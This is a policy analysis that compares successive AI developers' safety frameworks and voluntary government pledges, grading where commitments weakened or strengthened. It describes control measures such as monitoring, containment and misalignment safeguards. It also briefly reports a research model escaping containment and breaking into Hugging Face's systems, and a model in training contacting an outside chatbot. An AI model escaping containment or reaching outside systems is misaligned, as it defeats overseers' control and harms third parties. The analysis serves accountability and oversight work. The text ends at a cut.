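The grades below compare version 1.0 with version 3.4. They cover only the policy, not the separate document in which Anthropic describes how it complies with the law.

| Feature | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Strong: a promise to pause, with a narrow emergency exception | Middling: firm duties to report, modest ones on safeguards, and a conditional duty to delay |
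| Precision | Middling: exact testing rules and ASL-3 safeguards, but higher levels mostly undefined | Middling: a detailed AI research threshold, but safeguards that turn on a "strong argument" |
| Scope | Middling: training and deployment | Middling: sabotage and risky internal models added, nuclear and radiological risks gone |
| Verification | Weak: mainly internal checks | Middling: regular Risk Reports, a yearly outside check on procedure, and outside review in some cases |
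| Consequence | Strong: no further scaling without the safeguards | Weak: usually an explanation in a report |
| Revisability | Weak: Anthropic could rewrite it alone | Weak: Anthropic can still rewrite it alone, with board approval and a logged change but no notice period |

The METR reviews show that verification has clearly improved, but this does not fully replace the commitment Anthropic removed. Under version 1.0, Anthropic was supposed to stop the work if safeguards were found to have fallen behind. An outside reviewer can publish the same finding under version 3.4, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still decide to go ahead.

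## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, while OpenAI has published only two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again, but it does not appear to have published a third version by early December. Because there are so few revisions to compare, much of this case study concerns how OpenAI has interpreted and applied the framework's wording.

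### From four levels to two

The beta, which OpenAI (2023) published on 18 December, tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that could copy themselves or do AI research autonomously. OpenAI would rate each risk low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every rating with safeguards was high or lower.

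Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two levels, High and Critical, and now defines both by what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model makes possible a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

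OpenAI said it dropped the lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is only partly right, since medium had been the highest level of risk allowed to remain after safeguards. Version 2 replaces that limit with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, assesses whether safeguards meet this requirement, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

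OpenAI had a good reason to change how it checks its safeguards. Under the beta, it was to rerun the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it later called flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on such a test even if a patient attacker could get round the refusals. OpenAI must now list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether that safeguard works well enough. But the framework doesn't specify how well a safeguard has to work. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

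Version 2 made some thresholds easier to reach and others harder. In the beta, a model could become Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across all software projects. In version 2 it only has to do so in many hardened, critical systems, so the stricter rules apply sooner. For biology, OpenAI removed a test that made a model Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known weapon. The threshold for AI research became more measurable and probably harder to reach. The beta's example was a model that could find and validate a doubling of computing efficiency on its own. Version 2 requires a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

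### Persuasion and unknown risks

Version 2 tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria, but does not say which ones persuasion fails. It now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need a society-wide response.

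The beta's critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that society could not cope with such a model even if it prepared in advance, and that a company should track risks long before they become problems. His argument is stronger than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's other policies may handle today's propaganda well but don't commit it to withholding a model that becomes far more persuasive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance from May 2026, does include harmful manipulation as a risk tier.

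OpenAI gave a stronger reason for no longer tracking nuclear and radiological weapons. It said much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk. It moved these weapons to a new list of Research Categories, which also includes long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). OpenAI promises to study and develop tests for these risks, but has set no capability thresholds for them.

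The Research Categories also partly replace a promise in the beta. In 2023 OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete and set up a continuing workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". Version 2 has no such workstream, and OpenAI no longer promises to look for risks it hasn't noticed. It will review its categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, which is useful for risks it already knows about.

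### Changes missing from the log

Version 2 ends with a change log that lists twelve items and gives reasons for several of them. The log helps readers, but it omits many of the weaker provisions.

| Beta | Version 2 | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning appears only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | None |
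| Tests throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Tests before deployment, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify them | None |
| Independent third parties will audit test results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and it is available | None |
| A continuing search for unknown risks | Periodic review of the categories | None |
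| Monthly reports to leadership and the board | The board can ask for reports | None |
| Safety drills, recommended at least once a year | No drills required | OpenAI prefers continuous testing of its safeguards |

Fine-tuning is extra training for a particular purpose, and a model fine-tuned to help with cyberattacks may reveal abilities that the ordinary version doesn't show. Version 2 still requires tests on a model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, so the loss is smaller than it first looks. The unstated reasoning seems to be that customers who can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers can't freely retrain it.

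OpenAI uses these tests to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need High security, which depends partly on what a thief could do with stolen weights. If the testers assume that nobody will steal the weights, they assume the protection is already in place before deciding whether the model needs it.

The change to outside audits is a plainer case of dilution. The beta committed OpenAI to audits but let it decide how often they took place. Version 2 also lets OpenAI decide whether they take place at all.

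OpenAI also removed the named duties of its Preparedness team, which under the beta ran the tests, watched for new risks and wrote the monthly reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Disbanding it would have contradicted the beta but not version 2, which doesn't require the team to exist.

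### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 introduced a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and may then adjust only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
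- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2, repeats the conditions in slightly different words. The conditions are fairly demanding for a clause of this type. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy let Anthropic act when a rival was about to pass a threshold, while OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's system exists. OpenAI would also have to say publicly that it was using the clause.

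The conditions on risk are weaker than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, a second such model may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could most easily satisfy the first condition in the situation the clause is meant for. Almost any safeguards OpenAI keeps will also be more protective than those of a rival that has none. OpenAI makes both judgments itself. The change log describes the clause as clarifying OpenAI's focus on marginal risk, although the beta contained no equivalent exception.

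The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk already created by other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without formally adjusting any requirement, in which case the duty to tell the public might not apply.

### What became clearer or stronger

OpenAI said it needed a new version because more capable models would require reliable safeguards, and because it was releasing models too often to depend only on slow, expert-led tests. Version 2 adds automated tests for every covered model, with deeper studies to check them. A new Safeguards Report must describe each route to severe harm, the protections against it and the remaining risk. OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for each major deployment.

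The biggest improvement concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The beta contained little on this beyond a requirement for dependable evidence that a critical model would not start catastrophic tasks without being told to. Version 2 describes protections against a misaligned model in detail and extends them to use inside OpenAI. It also states more bluntly that OpenAI must "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

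| Feature | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Strong: no deployment above medium risk after safeguards | Middling: safeguards required, but with a competitor clause |
| Precision | Middling: four defined levels, which OpenAI called speculative | Middling: clearer thresholds, but no standard for "sufficiently minimize" |
| Scope | Middling: four risks and a search for others | Middling: persuasion and nuclear risks untracked, misalignment during internal use added |
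| Verification | Middling: independent audits, on OpenAI's timetable | Weak: optional outside testing, though OpenAI publishes results |
| Consequence | Strong: no deployment, or no further development | Strong: the same, with an explicit halt for Critical models |
| Revisability | Weak: OpenAI's leadership decides, subject to its board | Weak: the same |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so it was also the first test of some of the new rules. Under version 2, that classification calls for strong security and safeguards against misuse. For large-scale internal deployment, OpenAI must also "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment".

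The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, argued that the last requirement applied. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

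That standard would require OpenAI to show that it had dealt with every plausible known way for a misaligned model to escape human control and cause severe harm. OpenAI could do this on any of five grounds: the model can't act autonomously, it reliably applies human values, it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm, people and monitoring systems would catch it in time, or it lacks the access it would need. The framework's examples of safeguards include a second AI that watches the model's actions, human approval for those actions, logs that nobody can edit, and restricted internet access. OpenAI calls these illustrations and does not promise to use any particular one.

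OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were meant only for models that also had long-range autonomy, meaning they could carry out a long series of actions towards something like a cyberattack without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to measure this ability.

Part of the framework's text supports OpenAI. Beside the list of safeguards, the framework explains that a High cyber model could evade monitoring and containment "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A reader could take that phrase as a condition on the safeguards. The column with the requirement is also headed "guidelines".

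But the requirement itself contains no such condition. The entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any tracked category, although OpenAI labels this a "potential response". Most importantly, lack of autonomy is already one of the five grounds on which OpenAI can meet the standard. The framework therefore allows for a model that can't act alone, but OpenAI is supposed to demonstrate this, and it had just said it had no robust test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the language was not ambiguous. The wording is untidy, but it fits the critics' reading better than OpenAI's.

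The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered. OpenAI's leadership appoints that group and can act without it, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Critics raised the dispute under California's SB 53, but Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disagreements before a model is released.

The commitment weakened here although its wording didn't change. Critics read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of any model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI interprets it as also requiring the model to have long-range autonomy, and as long as OpenAI can't measure that, the safeguards requirement may never take effect. OpenAI's interpretation weakens the obligation and narrows its scope, but no change log records this, and comparing the two versions of the framework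 wouldn't reveal it. An outsider has to compare the framework with each model's safety report, which OpenAI made easier in this case by acknowledging the problem on page 29.

A company can be more cautious about a condition it cannot measure. Version 2 itself suggests assuming a conservative upper bound on the capabilities of models that may be sandbagging, and OpenAI could have assumed autonomy in the same way. It also had some time to amend the clause openly, since Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was already planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. An amendment would still have needed a good reason, but readers could have seen and judged it.

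### A precise promise that nobody could check

An earlier OpenAI promise was clearly worded. In July 2023, the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The beta framework, published that December, named the team among those that would help recommend safeguards.

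OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that it never received the share OpenAI had promised. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received.

The pledge was far more precise than "sufficiently minimize", but it did not specify how much compute the team would get each year or who would track it. The 20 percent applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's internal records to know whether it was keeping the pledge.

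### Astra and the duty to halt

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the framework's strictest rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced stricter security requirements and paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

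In July, an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped its containment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then suspended one type of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first Critical model and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

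Whether this counted as the promised halt again depends on how one reads the framework. It required OpenAI to stop development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it never defined that standard. If the controls introduced in August were the standard, any work that complied with them could continue. If OpenAI needed a complete standard first, it should have stopped all development of Astra once it considered the model Critical. The public documents don't show what standard the company had settled on internally, or when.

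OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. This did not happen. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, so OpenAI was applying the framework's most demanding rule while preparing to replace the framework.

OpenAI's practice did become stricter. It made a considerable sacrifice by delaying important research. It was also cautious about Astra's cyber abilities, whereas in February it did not treat uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to apply the safeguards. By late September, it wanted documented safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of the kind it had paused. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines and says a framework to codify them is in preparation.

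OpenAI set out its newer safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors all of their output during research, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of an order. The summary also describes an incident on 20 September in which a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

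These measures are more precise than almost anything in version 2, and outsiders could in principle test a figure like 35 seconds. But a separate document describes them as current practice, so OpenAI could relax them without revising the Preparedness Framework.

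## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have also rewritten their frameworks since early 2025, with less explanation than Anthropic or OpenAI gave. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft *Risk Management Framework* in February 2025 and a finished version on 20 August, three months later than it had promised in the draft. It rewrote the document as the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* in December 2025 and rewrote it again in June 2026. Meta replaced its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026.

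SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. The researchers added that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company publishes no change log. xAI has never included one in its framework. The log in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework only listed earlier versions and their dates.

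| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Published reason | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Accelerating "from historical rates" | Only a general claim of sharper definitions | Dilution of precision |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattack costs cut by "an order of magnitude or more" | "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same general claim | Dilution of precision |
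| Google DeepMind | Three named councils as examples of who approves response plans | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" reviews safety cases | None | Dilution of precision |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | None | Dilution of obligation |
| Google DeepMind | Periodic review of safeguards, with four sources of information | "post-market monitoring" | None | Dilution, partly reversed in 3.1 |
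| Google DeepMind | Adopting the framework "may depend" on rivals | Release decisions weigh rivals' safeguards | A rival's lax model lowers the added risk | Mixed |
| xAI | "would immediately notify" law enforcement | "may notify", if xAI finds it "warranted" | None | Dilution of obligation |
| xAI | Outside red teams "will" test safeguards | No such promise | None | Dilution of verification |
| xAI | Two numerical limits for release | No published numbers | None | Dilution of precision |
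| Meta | "we will stop development" and apply listed measures | "we will implement the measures" | None | Less explicit |
| Meta | Thresholds for models that "uniquely enable" a threat | Models that "substantially contribute" to one | Only a general claim of more rigour | Strengthening |

### Numbers in the thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the first level for AI research if it could make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (for example, twice as fast), or already had. Google removed the example and the dates in version 3.0, so it is no longer clear what counts as substantial or which years to compare with. If the "historical rates" in version 3.0 come to include years when AI was already speeding up research, the threshold will get harder to reach.

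Google also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". A model now reaches this level only after it has accelerated progress. By then, the stronger security that Google recommends for such models may be overdue. Google partly addresses this with alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level and can draw on evidence about the pace of Google's own research.

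A doubling is hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its own AI research threshold. That might have justified a new test, but Google didn't give this reason or offer another test.

The cyber thresholds also lost a number. Version 2.0 of Google's framework had one level for models that drastically reduced the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, and another for models that made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Version 3.0 has a single, vaguer level for models that give "sufficient uplift" to cause extra harm on a severe scale. Google's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), presented the new definitions as sharper. This is fair for the highest AI research level, though not for the cyber level. The AI research level used to require a model to automate the whole research pipeline, and now requires one to do the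 work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons now also covers help to somewhat better-resourced attackers.

xAI first added numbers and then removed them. Its February draft listed tests with limits of "X%" and an example beside each. One example was a score of 15 percent on a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists average 22.1 percent. The draft also applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. The August version covered current models and set two real limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

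These limits were a real gain in precision and scope, but the tests behind them measured rather little. The biology and chemistry questions were internal, so outsiders couldn't repeat that test, and a model could pass the other test, MASK, while lying almost half the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Neither limit covered cyberattacks, although the draft had proposed limits on two cyber tests. xAI also dropped its proposed tests of whether a model seeks power or resists changes to its values.

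In June 2026 xAI removed both limits without explanation and published no replacement limit. It now says it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, but doesn't publish the tiers in the framework. The change would have been a correction if xAI had replaced MASK with a better test of misalignment and explained why.

Meta made its thresholds easier to reach. In 2025 it based them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta could argue that a dangerous model fell short because attackers had other ways to do the same thing. Under the 2026 framework, a model need only "substantially contribute". Meta can no longer dismiss a danger on that ground alone, though someone must still judge what counts as substantial.

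### Promises to stop

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. This was one of the plainest promises any company had made. Meta would also apply listed measures, including limiting access to a small number of experts, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

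In the corresponding sentence of the 2026 version, Meta drops the words about stopping and promises only to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1". This doesn't prove that Meta withdrew the promise, because it may have shortened the sentence and left the details to the table. Elsewhere in the new framework, Meta writes that it "would deploy or develop" a model that contributes substantially to a threat once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". This implies that development should wait for safeguards, but it is a less direct commitment than a promise to stop.

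Meta hasn't explained the edit. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's post announcing the revision, calls the new framework "more rigorous" and promises to deploy only models that meet its standards, but doesn't mention stopping development. That was the firmest consequence in the old framework, so Meta should state whether the new one keeps it.

Google DeepMind never promised to pause development or deployment. In version 2.0 of its framework, it said only that its response plan "may involve" putting either on hold if available safeguards might not be enough. It dropped that sentence from version 3.0 but tightened the rule on releases. Under version 2.0, a model's safety case, the argument that its risks are low enough, needed internal approval only before general public release. Version 3.0 requires that approval before any external release of a model that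 has reached a critical level for misuse. For development, Google now asks only that security be adequate, and it doesn't explicitly mention pausing or state what it will do if security falls short.

xAI moved in the opposite direction. In the draft, safeguards counted as adequate "only if" test results were within the stated limits, though xAI allowed for exceptions where the benefits of a release outweighed the risks. By August the need for some safeguards merely "may depend" on test results. The June 2026 version, which borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice, is much stricter on paper. xAI will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This is the firmest obligation in any of its four versions, and the only one that clearly extends to development. Without the numerical limits, though, outsiders have no way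 to tell when xAI ought to find a risk unacceptable.

### xAI's emergency plan

The February draft also said that if xAI learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control of an AI system, it "would take steps to stop or prevent that event". The possible steps were to notify law enforcement immediately, cut off the accounts involved, shut the system down, and review what had gone wrong. xAI promised to act but kept some choice over which steps to take, because it introduced them with "including potentially".

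In August xAI changed both the promise and the steps. Under the new text, xAI "may take steps such as the following", and each of the four steps is also something it "may" do. It would contact the police only if it decided this was warranted. The draft already addressed the reasonable concern about reporting false alarms by applying only to imminent threats of significant harm. Taken literally, the August text would let xAI learn of an approaching catastrophe and do nothing without breaking its own policy. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI half marks for its incident procedures because it had described them in some detail but made every step discretionary.

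xAI kept this list in December 2025, when it rewrote the framework for California's SB 53. That law makes published frameworks binding, but a company can hardly violate a promise that it "may" do something. In June 2026 xAI restored part of the duty. It will investigate critical incidents and imminent threats, and act to contain incidents "if necessary". It removed the step on notifying the police, and promises to send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires them. That makes the commitment firmer, but adds nothing to what the law already demands.

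### Outside testing and internal decisions

In the draft, xAI promised that internal and qualified external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test Grok's safeguards. The August version has no such promise. xAI did cite independent assessments of its models' hacking ability, so it was still using outside testers for some purposes. It also said it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of the information it publishes, but this covers documents, not testing. In December, xAI assigned periodic audits of the framework to its "risk owners", the staff responsible for reducing particular risks, who would have been checking their own work. The June version no longer includes these audits.

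Google DeepMind became vaguer about its internal checks. In version 2.0 of its framework, it said that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold. The council would also periodically review how the company implemented the framework. Version 3.0 names no council and doesn't specify who approves response plans. Google may have wanted to avoid rewriting the document after every reorganisation, but it could have named the responsible positions instead, as Meta did in its 2026 framework. Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk are responsible for deployment decisions under that framework.

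In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added a governance section that refers to clearly defined responsibilities but doesn't say who has them. A member of the GovAI team found the section thin in a 2026 review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and noted that it doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google's commitment to follow up after a release also became weaker. Google had said that it "will" update a model's safety case through red teaming and new threat analysis. It had also said that it should review its safeguards periodically, using misuse reports, further tests, monitoring statistics and changes in the wider risk. In version 3.0, Google says it "may" update the safety case and safeguards if monitoring shows a need. It did add that an internal body would review any material update to a safety case. This adds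 a check on updates, but doesn't require anyone to look for the problems that would call for one.

Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave Google the highest mark of the twelve companies for monitoring whether safeguards still work, citing this sentence, which was still more explicit than anything its rivals had written. A high score for the current text can therefore hide a weakening that is visible only when the text is compared with the previous version. In version 3.1 Google specified that the monitoring includes information about incidents, but kept the word "may".

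### Measuring risk against rivals

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar rules. It removed this broad condition in version 3.0, but made comparisons with rivals part of the decision to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can count this as evidence that its own release would add little risk.

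Google explained this reasoning, and outsiders can check whether such a rival model exists. Like the argument for OpenAI's clause, it is sound for a single release. But if several developers reason this way, each can lower its safeguards to match the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. Google does not have to announce when it relies on a comparison, whereas OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of its competitor clause.

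The change to Google's security rules is harder to defend. Version 2.0 allowed weaker security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 allows it if comparable public models have weaker security. The exemption no longer depends on whether those models have caused harm, so the change dilutes the rules, even though Google narrowed its general exit in the same revision.

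### What Google added

Version 3.0 also widened the framework. Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Models that reach an AI research threshold now need an approved safety case before large-scale use inside Google as well as before release. These additions are substantial, but they don't make up for the vaguer thresholds and weaker follow-up on risks the framework already covered.

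Google weakened its approach to misalignment in version 3.0 of its framework, then made it stronger than before in version 3.1. In version 2.0, it proposed monitoring the written reasoning of models that might be able to undermine human control, and testing that monitoring with red teams. In version 3.0, it called this section "illustrative only" and dropped the tests. In version 3.1, it replaced the section with a commitment covering models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out a serious loss of control. Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from these models, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable.

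This is one of two new Tracked Capability Levels, which take effect at a lower level of harm than the Critical Capability Levels. The other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google also raised its recommended security for all misuse thresholds from a level close to RAND's SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which covers insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic had reduced its own coverage of insiders a year earlier. The GovAI reviewer considered Google's update a meaningful improvement, but noted that the framework doesn't specify when Google would involve outside experts or what information they would get.

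## Voluntary pledges made to governments, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

AI developers have made three major pledges to governments: the eight commitments to the White House that began in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. All three are voluntary and set no penalties, although consumer law may sometimes reach a company that breaks a public promise. They might seem harder to abandon than a company's own framework, which it can rewrite at any time, because they are made to a government alongside other companies. They differ mainly in whether they name a threshold, a duty to stop, an outside checker and a date.

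### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
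- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests;
- do research on risks to society;
- help with major social problems, such as climate change and disease.

These commitments covered models that were more powerful than earlier ones, but set no threshold for dangerous capability. In July the White House limited them to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company some way behind the leaders might not have built a covered model for years. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The new test applied to companies that the old one would have missed,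 though both exempted models already in use.

A signatory could test a model, find a severe danger, report it and release the model anyway, because the companies had not promised to stop developing or releasing models under any conditions. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a law firm's summary, says independent experts were to do some of the testing. But nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking whether they kept their promises. The White House said the companies had chosen to act "immediately" but gave no deadlines. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

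### What outsiders could confirm

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text of the eight commitments. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The researchers searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. For each indicator, they gave a company one point if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and none otherwise.

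The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60 percent. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments, so companies could usually keep a promise and show that they had.

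Companies did far worse on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, or eight of a possible 48 points across three indicators and 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points between them. The other 11 companies, which were Meta, Inflection and every company that signed after the first round, scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the result doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and security is where they have the best reasons for secrecy. But secrecy only partly excuses them, since a company can say that it has an insider threat programme without revealing how it works. Some of the low scorers also mostly don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues consider the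 promise about weights a poor fit for them.

A high score is also limited evidence, because the researchers used only what companies published about themselves and excluded leaks and press reports. A yes-or-no score can't distinguish a thorough programme from a token one. The study can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because a company might have tested its models just as much without it. The scores show that, about a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm roughly half of what the companies had promised.

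The study also shows how vague the promises were. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which nobody can score without first deciding what the word means. Wang and colleagues had to develop some of their criteria while scoring. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, assign duties to companies according to what they build, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing.

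### The promise made at Seoul

The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments published, are much closer to the research proposals of 2023. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

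Of the three pledges, only Seoul's combines a threshold with a duty to stop. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The pledge also calls for outside testing only where appropriate. Companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

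The Seoul commitments also have the best rule on revision. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they promised to tell the public what changed and why.

### How the companies kept it

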